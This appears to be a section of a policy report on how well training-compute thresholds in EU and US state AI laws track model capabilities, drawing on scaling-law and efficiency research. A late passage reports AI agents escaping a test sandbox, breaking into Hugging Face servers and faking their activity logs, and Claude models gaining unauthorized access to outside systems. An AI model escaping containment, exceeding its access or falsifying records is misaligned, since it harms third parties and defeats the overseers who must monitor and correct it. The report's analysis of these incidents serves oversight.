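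## How well training compute forecasts capabilities

The placement argument depends on the testable claim that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which amount of training compute. Researchers can forecast pretraining loss well and average scores over many tests fairly well, but their forecasts of a single ability range from good to useless, mostly depending on whether existing models already have some of it. Most of the evidence comes from models that share methods and data, so a legislature's forecasting problem is harder than the one in these studies.

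### Forecasting the loss

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used scaling law. With N for parameters and D for training tokens, it is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict every next word. Researchers train many small models and choose the values of E, A, B, α and β that best fit the results.

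Training compute C is roughly 6ND, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to trade a larger model against more data. With the best possible trade, the formula simplifies to

L − E = K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

and K is another constant.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that α and β are both 0.3, E is 1.70, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a loss of 2.20. Then γ is 0.15, and more compute can lower that loss by at most 0.50. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the removable part by 10^−0.15, or about 0.71, so the law forecasts a loss of 2.05 at 10^25 FLOP and 1.95 at 10^26.

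Scaling laws can predict loss at far more compute than was used to fit them. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a scaling law to models of particle-collision data, each trained with at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP. The law predicted the losses of five larger models to within 1%, including one trained with 113 times as much compute.

The law has to be fitted carefully, though. The two most influential studies of language models, from 2020 and 2022, disagreed about how to divide compute between parameters and data, and developers who followed the first gave their models too little data. Lourie and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with small models to hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. They could see no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of settings at each model size, but they found an accurate one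 when they tried 256. Their laws extrapolated well over about a factor of ten. Beyond that, separate samples of training runs gave very different estimates of E, and the forecasts diverged.

### Averages over many tests

The average score on a collection of tasks can be predictable even when performance on each task is not. Suppose models start passing each of 100 tasks at a different amount of training compute, and these amounts are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. The average score then rises by 25 points with every tenfold increase in compute. Within that range, a forecaster could confidently predict the score of a model trained with ten times more compute without knowing which 25 additional tasks it will pass.

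*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Gadre and colleagues that found clearer trends in the combined results of dozens of tests than in individual tests. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) cites Owen (2024), among others, as showing that forecasts can be very accurate once models have started to improve at a task.

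More recent evidence suggests that some of these relationships also hold over time. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the ranking that Hooker studied. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve showing the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute do not exceed, then checked it against models from the next few months. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. The curve for difficult mathematics kept moving up. Mathematics was also the main exception in a test of about 2,400 other open models released up to March 2026.

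This is good evidence that compute can remain informative for about a year, but it isn't evidence about larger models, because Zhang and colleagues checked their period-by-period forecasts only within the range of compute they had already observed. Their main measure is also easy to score well on. A forecast that ignored compute missed the 98% target by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve.

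The larger problem for a law about catastrophic risk is that the harm would come from a particular ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. That ability can appear earlier or later than expected even if average performance improves as predicted.

### Why a single score is harder to predict

Schaeffer and colleagues studied how predictability is lost when researchers convert a model's loss into a test score. Across five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they calculated how closely the result on each question tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions.

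Multiple-choice scoring depends on how the probability a model gives the correct answer compares with those it gives the other listed answers. When the researchers rescaled the probabilities so that the listed answers added up to one, only about 40% of questions still had a correlation above 0.75 between training compute and score. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

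Suppose, for example, that a model answering a two-option question gives the correct answer a probability of 10% and the wrong answer 5%, so it picks the correct one. The remaining probability goes to words that aren't options. A larger model gives the correct answer 20% and the wrong answer 30%, so it gets the question wrong even though the probability of the correct answer has doubled. Forecasting the score therefore also requires predicting the probabilities of specific wrong answers. The Brier score, which smoothed out some jumps in the dispute over measures, did not restore the lost correlation.

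In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues' study to count how often the forecasts work. Scores on 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate. The pattern also depended on the set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another that offered fewer answer choices.

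Lourie, Hu and Cho counted a task as predictable only if its scores closely fitted one simple kind of trend, so their 39% figure doesn't measure the share of abilities that anyone could ever forecast. They counted a sudden S-shaped rise as a failure, although Ruan found that researchers can predict some of these rises from smaller models.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They skipped the loss and fitted a formula directly to accuracy, after rescaling multiple-choice scores so that guessing counted as zero:

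−log(accuracy) = A/C^α

They fitted A and α separately for each of twelve benchmarks, using models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. For models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute, the formula's predicted scores were off by an average of two percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Forecasting the loss first and converting it to a score gave relative errors more than three times as large, because errors in the first step carried over into the second.

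The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues left out results less than five points above chance, so their method works only after an ability has begun to appear. The method also depends on the training data. Models trained only on general web text stayed at chance on code and mathematics. Even the study's largest models used less than 1/200 of the compute in the EU threshold. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), an attempt to learn the shapes of these curves from past training runs, still describes reliable forecasting of individual tasks as a challenge.

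### Abilities that begin at a certain loss

Some abilities that look erratic when plotted against compute look much more regular when plotted against loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports on more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were general exams and mathematics problems in the two languages, models stayed near chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores.

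Someone who knew this level in advance could use a scaling law to calculate when the ability would appear. But while every existing model is still above it, their flat scores give no hint of where it is. A small mistake about the level then becomes a large mistake about compute, because loss falls so slowly. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

C = [K/(L − E)]^(1/γ)

With γ at 0.15, the exponent 1/γ is about 6.7. The invented example from before gives these results:

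| Loss at which the ability begins | Training compute needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 2.05 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 2.00 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 1.95 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

So an uncertainty of 0.05 either way covers almost the whole distance between the European and American thresholds. An error in E has a similar effect. If E were 1.75 instead of 1.70, an ability that begins at a loss of 2.00 would need about 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.0 × 10^25. Lourie and colleagues found in 2026 that E is very hard to estimate from small models.

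The figure of 2.2 also can't be applied to other models, because losses aren't directly comparable when developers use different text or split it into tokens differently. The study doesn't show that more abilities will appear at lower losses, and its researchers warn that larger models may not bring new tipping points.

### Forecasting an ability that no model has yet

Snell and colleagues found a way to get some information out of models that are still at chance. They fine-tuned these models on examples of the task in question and saw that the fine-tuned versions began to improve at a higher loss, which means that weaker models could do the task. More examples moved the starting point further. They fitted a curve to this shift:

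loss at onset = k × (log n)^a + c

where n is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, a and c are constants. Extending the curve back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast of when models will manage the task without fine-tuning.

Researchers tested this method on the open OpenLLaMA models, using partly trained versions of the 3-billion-parameter model to forecast what the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models would do. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss at which the ability appeared, and often much closer. They then left out the stronger versions to see how early the method worked. It succeeded with models trained on 4.3 times less compute than the ability required on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on a grammar test and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

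This is progress on a problem that had no known solution, but the forecasts don't extend far. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance on a coding test from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, though results on individual problems were less regular. In that case, however, the smaller models could already solve some of the problems. Snell and colleagues say that high-stakes uses may need forecasts that extend much further than theirs.

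The researchers also tried the method on a harder case, the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, could solve almost none of them. The method predicted that the ability would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but there was no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this against.

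The method requires someone to name the ability and collect examples of it, so it can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought of. For a dangerous ability, it would mean deliberately training a model to do the dangerous task. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may work less well when a model has to combine many skills, as an AI agent does, which makes the method less promising for forecasting something like an autonomous cyberattack.

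### When chance decides

All of these forecasts assume that an ability has a definite starting point. The addition experiments in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* suggest that this isn't always so. The researchers trained 200 copies of a small model at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They found that the random seed could determine whether a model learned the skill.

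The smallest models never succeeded. Successful copies first appeared quite suddenly at a certain size, and above that size the share of copies that succeeded grew gradually. Researchers usually train only one copy at each size, so they could see either a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the random seed.

They found something similar in language models, using a method that takes less compute than training each one from scratch. They took two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last layer to random values, and retrained 80 versions of each on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 10% exam questions in the mixture, versions of the smaller model split into two groups, one of which couldn't answer in the right format. Versions of the larger model all did about as well as guessing or better. Training loss didn't split into groups this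 way, so a perfect forecast of the loss would not have been enough to predict which versions would learn the format.

If dangerous abilities behave like this, the probability of danger varies with the amount of compute, and no single amount separates safe models from dangerous ones. Suppose a training run has a 5% chance of producing a dangerous model at 10^25 FLOP, 30% at 3 × 10^25 and 80% at 10^26. If ten developers each train a model at 10^25 FLOP, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one model is dangerous is 40%.

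Tests of existing models also become less reassuring. In the earlier illustration with a fixed danger level, one harmless model trained with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP showed that danger must begin at a higher level of compute. Here, three models in a row at that scale would all be harmless about a third of the time. A legislature could still choose a threshold, but it would have to decide what probability of danger to accept in unexamined models below the threshold and allow for the number of developers training them.

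It is unclear how much of this applies to the largest models, because nobody trains dozens of copies of a model at 10^25 FLOP. In the Qwen experiment, the larger model learned the format every time, but that skill was well within its ability. Chance could matter more for a new ability that the largest models can only just learn.

### Forecasts measured in years

A forecast that reaches four times as much compute sounds abstract, but it can be converted into time. Kearns, using data from the research organization Epoch AI, puts the growth in training compute for language models at tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017. If that rate continued, the forecasts would reach this far:

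| What researchers forecast | Compute ahead | Time ahead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's average on a coding test | 1,000 times | 3.6 years |
| Loss of particle-physics models (*Predict before you train*) | 113 times | 2.5 years |
| Benchmark scores already above chance (Krajewski and colleagues) | 6.7 times | 1 year |
| Onset of ability on MMLU (Snell and colleagues) | 4.3 times | 9 months |
| Onset of ability on CommonsenseQA (Snell and colleagues) | 1.9 times | 4 months |

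If training compute grows more slowly, each forecast covers a longer period. But developers would then probably get more of their progress from better methods, which these forecasts hold fixed.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations is more than three years old. At Kearns's rate, training compute grows about 300-fold in three years. Only the GPT-4 forecast in the table covered an increase that large, and it concerned an ability that smaller models already had.

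The placement argument's third premise is therefore wrong about loss, too strong about abilities that models have begun to show, and close to right about abilities that no model has yet. The abilities that no model has yet matter most for a law about unprecedented harm. This evidence would not let a legislature say that a particular danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, let alone that the figure would stay correct for several years.

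A legislature would have a specific reason to accept a 10^26 FLOP threshold for a dangerous task if models trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP can't do that task and fine-tuning experiments show no sign that the ability will appear before 10^26. This assumes that such experiments forecast as well at this scale as they did on MMLU. If they forecast only as well as they did on CommonsenseQA, the tested models would need to have been trained with at least 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

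Such a reason would not hold for long. The forecasts by Krajewski and colleagues reach about a year ahead for abilities that models already show, which roughly matches California's yearly review of its definitions. For abilities that no model has yet, the forecasts would require more frequent reviews.

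## Capability gains that need no extra training compute

The forecasts in those studies all assume that developers keep training models in the same way, but developers change their methods all the time, and a better method can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. The proxy argument depends on such gains. In 2024 the evidence for them came mainly from small open models, but in November and December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on their own best models, and these figures make the argument considerably stronger.

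### Better algorithms and data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much less compute pretraining needs than it used to. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public text dataset. They trained small models with different combinations of the two and compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. Six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, so together they cut the compute needed by a factor of about 44.

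The 2019 training dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public datasets drew on the whole web, and some of their makers trained classifiers to select the text that improves a model most.

When an efficiency gain lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute, the legal count includes only the smaller total. The research behind the gain may take enormous amounts of compute, but the EU's count excludes that research, and the state definitions seem to do the same.

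Patel and Han's largest models used only 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the American threshold, so the result may not hold for large ones. They suspect that selecting text carefully matters less for a big model, which has the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also think the main benefit of better recipes may have been to make very large training runs possible. That kind of progress gives companies a reason to use more compute.

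Developers can also cut training compute without discovering anything new. According to Patel and Han, frontier models are "overtrained", meaning they are trained on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as would give the lowest loss for the same compute. Developers do this because smaller models are cheaper to run.

The scaling law for loss gives a rough idea of what this costs in training. Suppose again that α and β are both 0.3. At the best split between parameters and data, the terms A/N^α and B/D^β are equal, so call each of them 1. Making the model ten times smaller and using ten times as much text changes their sum from 2 to

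10^0.3 + 10^−0.3 ≈ 2.5

which is 25% higher. This part of the loss shrinks in proportion to C^0.15, so making up the difference takes 1.25^(1/0.15), or about 4.4 times as much compute. With these invented numbers, a company planning an overtrained run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP could get the same loss from about 7 × 10^25, below the American threshold. It would have to train a model nearly five times as large on less text, and the model would cost more to run.

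### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Reinforcement learning mostly changes how well a model uses what it has already learned. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and later training as letting the model access it. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the later improvement because, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things.

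Jared Kaplan is a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. The post, published on 4 December, compares the losses of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article about the post, reports these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
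|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Losses are comparable only between models from the same company. Scores rose 10.5 points across Anthropic's three Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025, with no visible change in loss. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either, but it scored only 10 points above GPT-4o and 12 below o3.

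In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's losses that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer a question, which a count of training compute leaves out.

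Among newer models too, a model with lower loss can be less capable. According to 机器之心, a model that Anthropic had internally in August 2026 scored 175.8 with a loss of 0.238. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 with a higher loss of 0.243.

Reinforcement learning does use training compute, which the EU and all three states count. It can therefore improve a model without pushing it over a threshold only if it uses little enough compute. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If reinforcement learning uses a tenth as much compute, the total is 6.6 × 10^25 and the model stays well below the American threshold. If it uses as much as pretraining, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the model crosses that threshold.

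The published figures don't show which of these cases is closer to the truth. OpenAI's chart plots loss against time, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute instead. GPT-4.5 is so large that ranking models by pretraining compute would probably put it above the more capable o3. Ranking them by total training compute might put o3 first if it had enough reinforcement learning.

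### Distillation

The EU's training-compute count for a distilled model includes the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the larger model that produced the data.

Suppose a company has a model with a trillion parameters that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Having it write a trillion tokens takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The company mixes these with 9 trillion other tokens and trains a model with 100 billion parameters:

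6 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

The small model's total under the EU rules is about 8 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold of 10^25. This total excludes the 5 × 10^26 operations used to train its teacher.

Compute thresholds are also hard to enforce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that compute rules have relied on developers' self-reported figures. Regulators had no independent technical way to check whether a developer had used distillation to get around a threshold.

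Distillation needs a larger model to learn from. If that model was above the threshold, its developer already had to examine it and may have found the danger before the small copy existed. Distillation is therefore a bigger problem for lasting control than for early warning. A better algorithm is worse for early warning than distillation is, because the first model with a dangerous ability might itself be below the threshold.

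### How fast 10^26 becomes 10^25

If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in

t = 1/log10(g) years

Patel and Han's 44-fold gain over six years averages about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a capability first reached with 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^25 after 3.6 years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates a gain of roughly threefold a year, which would shorten that time to 2.1 years. Patel and Han's figure covers only pretraining, so gains from reinforcement learning would be additional.

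New York's law takes effect a little over three years after Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 FLOP threshold. To cover the capabilities that took that much compute at the time, New York would need a threshold of about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the slower rate and 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the faster one.

Neither rate comes from models near the threshold, and efficiency gains can depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little or not at all in small training runs and more in large ones. Suppose a method multiplies effective compute by 2 at 10^25 FLOP and by 4 at 10^26. The larger run's lead in effective compute then widens from tenfold to twentyfold. A rate measured on the largest models would overstate how fast smaller developers catch up. If Patel and Han are right, better data may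 instead help small models most.

### Frontier models below 10^26

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, gave the most direct evidence at almost the same time as Kaplan's post. McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models take, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities, used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them considerably less.

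According to Kaplan, as reported by 机器之心, algorithms have improved so quickly that they account for most of the growth in capability, and total training compute is now a much weaker indicator of a model's ability than pretraining loss. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even without limiting the pace of its research.

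*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, which the state laws also count. It is unclear whether the figure also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which the EU counts.

Anthropic is not neutral, because it has called for a lower legal threshold since June 2026. But McCandlish is in a position to know the totals, and the claim is specific enough for a regulator to check. It is much better evidence for the proxy argument than the comparisons of open models from 2024, because it concerns models that are among the most capable ever released. The open models were all below the European threshold and far from the frontier.

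Outsiders had overestimated the training compute. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training runs, recalled putting the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After McCandlish's statement, Nesov used a figure about a quarter as large, which puts the models below the American threshold instead of well above it.

### What the largest runs still buy

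The word "most" allows for exceptions, which may be the strongest models. Nesov reads the statement as consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Some smaller models may also owe part of their ability to larger ones. For example, Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned from Mythos 5 through a form of distillation.

Nesov also guesses that methods introduced during 2026 roughly tripled effective compute. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer using those methods would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. If these guesses are right, the American threshold barely covers the most capable models. Another threefold gain would put a model as good as Fable 5 well below the threshold.

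David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, gives a higher figure. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said on 30 November that a 10^25 threshold would be about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. The article doesn't include model names or a calculation, so it is weaker evidence about Anthropic than McCandlish's statement. His figure could still be right for other companies or unreleased models. Nesov expects Anthropic's next large pretraining run, planned for January 2027, to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

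What is wrong with the threshold depends on how much compute each company uses. If Anthropic's rivals really train their best models with 10^27 FLOP, Anthropic has reached the frontier with less than a tenth of their compute. Compute would then be a poor way to rank the leading models, and no single number could separate the dangerous ones from the rest. If the rivals are also below 10^26 FLOP, compute may still rank models fairly well, and the problem is that the American threshold is too high, which lawmakers could correct by lowering it.

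Kaplan describes compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. So the company with the most chips may well keep finding the best methods first, as supporters of thresholds expect. But the experiments aren't part of any one model's training run, so a company can run any number of them without bringing a model closer to the 10^26 threshold.

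### Jumps or steady progress?

Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. Whether that is happening depends partly on the measure, because the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss changed abruptly in 2026, while capability scores have changed more steadily.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's losses on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Better prediction is therefore the thing to track. OpenAI measures it on held-out text from its own codebase. As before, e^(−loss) gives the model's typical probability for the correct token:

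| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The first two losses come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the other two from 机器之心. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

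OpenAI's capability jump may have come partly from more training compute, even though it appears not to have. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and use much larger training runs at the same time. This explanation is plausible, but without the compute totals, nobody outside the company can tell how much each factor contributed.

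Some of the change could also come from how it was measured. According to Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had little held-out text to test on. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, which could distort the comparison of those two models. Mowshowitz doubted that an artifact explained the result.

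METR found no acceleration of comparable size in the Epoch Capabilities Index, 机器之心 reports. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized in a note of 5 December that this is because models differ in how well they use many output tokens. A model that benefits greatly from long reasoning could then keep up on the index with one that predicts text better.

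The index instead shows progress speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before, around the time reasoning models arrived and companies turned to reinforcement learning. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on its own version of the index sped up 1.9-fold from October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

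METR thought that AI assistance with research had probably driven much of Anthropic's gain, but it had no decisive evidence. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, suggests instead that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and was about steady before and after. If this explanation is right, the speedup may not recur, and regulators could expect progress to continue at about the new speed.

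Individual models can still jump in capability, as o1 did when it scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o at the same loss. But the overall trend shows no single point at which training compute stopped being informative about capability, so Heim and Koessler were broadly right that the link between the two would weaken gradually.

They were too optimistic about the time this would give regulators. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were below the law's threshold. The public learned this only in December 2026, when an executive voluntarily disclosed it. Regulators can use the time a slow decline gives them only if they can see the decline, and for that they need developers to report compute and capability for models both above and below the threshold.

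The pace of progress can also change between reviews. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, and its unreleased model is at 0.732. Reaching that range would take OpenAI about one and a half to two and a half years at its pace before 2026, but only two and a half to four months at its 2026 pace. California's yearly review of its definitions would probably come in time at the earlier pace, but it could easily come too late at the 2026 pace.

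## What the legal thresholds have missed, and the other triggers on offer

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. That July, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that AI agents running on two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. Many people expected SB 53 to cover the incident, but according to state officials, the law did not require OpenAI to report it.

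### Why SB 53 did not cover the incident

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The official almost certainly meant the law's definition of a "critical safety incident", not its training-compute threshold.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, work through that definition, which is identical in California, New York and Illinois. It has four categories. Three apply only if the incident caused actual harm, starting with bodily injury, and nobody was physically hurt in this one. The fourth requires no harm, but a frontier model must have met all of these conditions:

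- It used deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior.
- Its behavior demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought every condition was debatable. The evidence of deception has since strengthened, because METR's investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, as Mission Local reports. The condition about evaluations is probably met too. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking skill. The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy,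 and Arnold and Llerena consider the incident far from the mass injury or billion-dollar damage the statute describes.

SB 53's definition of an incident is therefore the most likely reason the law didn't apply. OpenAI doesn't publish its models' training compute, so outsiders can't check whether the two models were above 10^26 FLOP. If both were below it, a broader definition wouldn't have helped, because the law covers only frontier models. But Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That bill used the same 10^26 figure. If Wiener is right, the compute threshold didn't keep SB 53 from applying, and critics can't fairly cite this incident as evidence that compute fails as a proxy.

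The threshold may have mattered more in incidents at Anthropic. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the August hearing. SB 53 didn't cover these cases either. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so the law may not have applied to some of the models involved at all.

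Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that a company must report an incident only after establishing that it shows increased risk, although reports are meant to help the government find that out. A good initial filter avoids this problem because people can apply it before they know whether there is any danger. In this respect, SB 53's compute threshold is better designed than its definition of an incident.

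European law might not have done much better. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the EU's reporting duty also has key limitations, and recommends that regulators interpret it according to its purpose so that similar incidents are reported.

### California's November report

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the incident, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In September Newsom ordered a review, and on 18 November the state published the result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. California's Government Operations Agency developed it in consultation with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists its main recommendations:

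- The state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
- Companies should undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment.
- They should report more kinds of safety incident.
- They should have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

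Some of this was in SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. CalMatters called the shutdown power an "AI kill switch" in its headline, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

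Standards for all AI companies would remove the gap below 10^26 FLOP, at least in theory. A baseline could be cheap enough for everyone to follow, but independent testing at every stage is expensive, and a two-person start-up that trains a small translation model can't reasonably undergo it. Legislators who turn the recommendations into a bill will probably need some way to decide which models face the expensive requirements, which is what the compute threshold is used for now.

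The shutdown power and the cap on self-improvement don't need such a threshold. Evidence that a particular model is dangerous would justify a shutdown, and the cap would apply to an activity, whatever the model's size.

### More and more models above the European threshold

Critics of the EU threshold complain that it covers too many models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning estimate that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and only two exceeded 10^26. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (both 90% intervals).

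Kumar and Manning's forecast starts from the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They estimate how much of it companies will use to train models for release, then divide that amount among models of different sizes. In the past, models in a size class ten times larger have together received about ten times as much compute. Each of those models also takes about ten times as much compute, so every class contains about the same number of models.

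This explains why the count above a fixed threshold speeds up. If n models a year appear in each tenfold range, and the largest training run is d powers of ten above the threshold, then

new models above the threshold each year ≈ n × d

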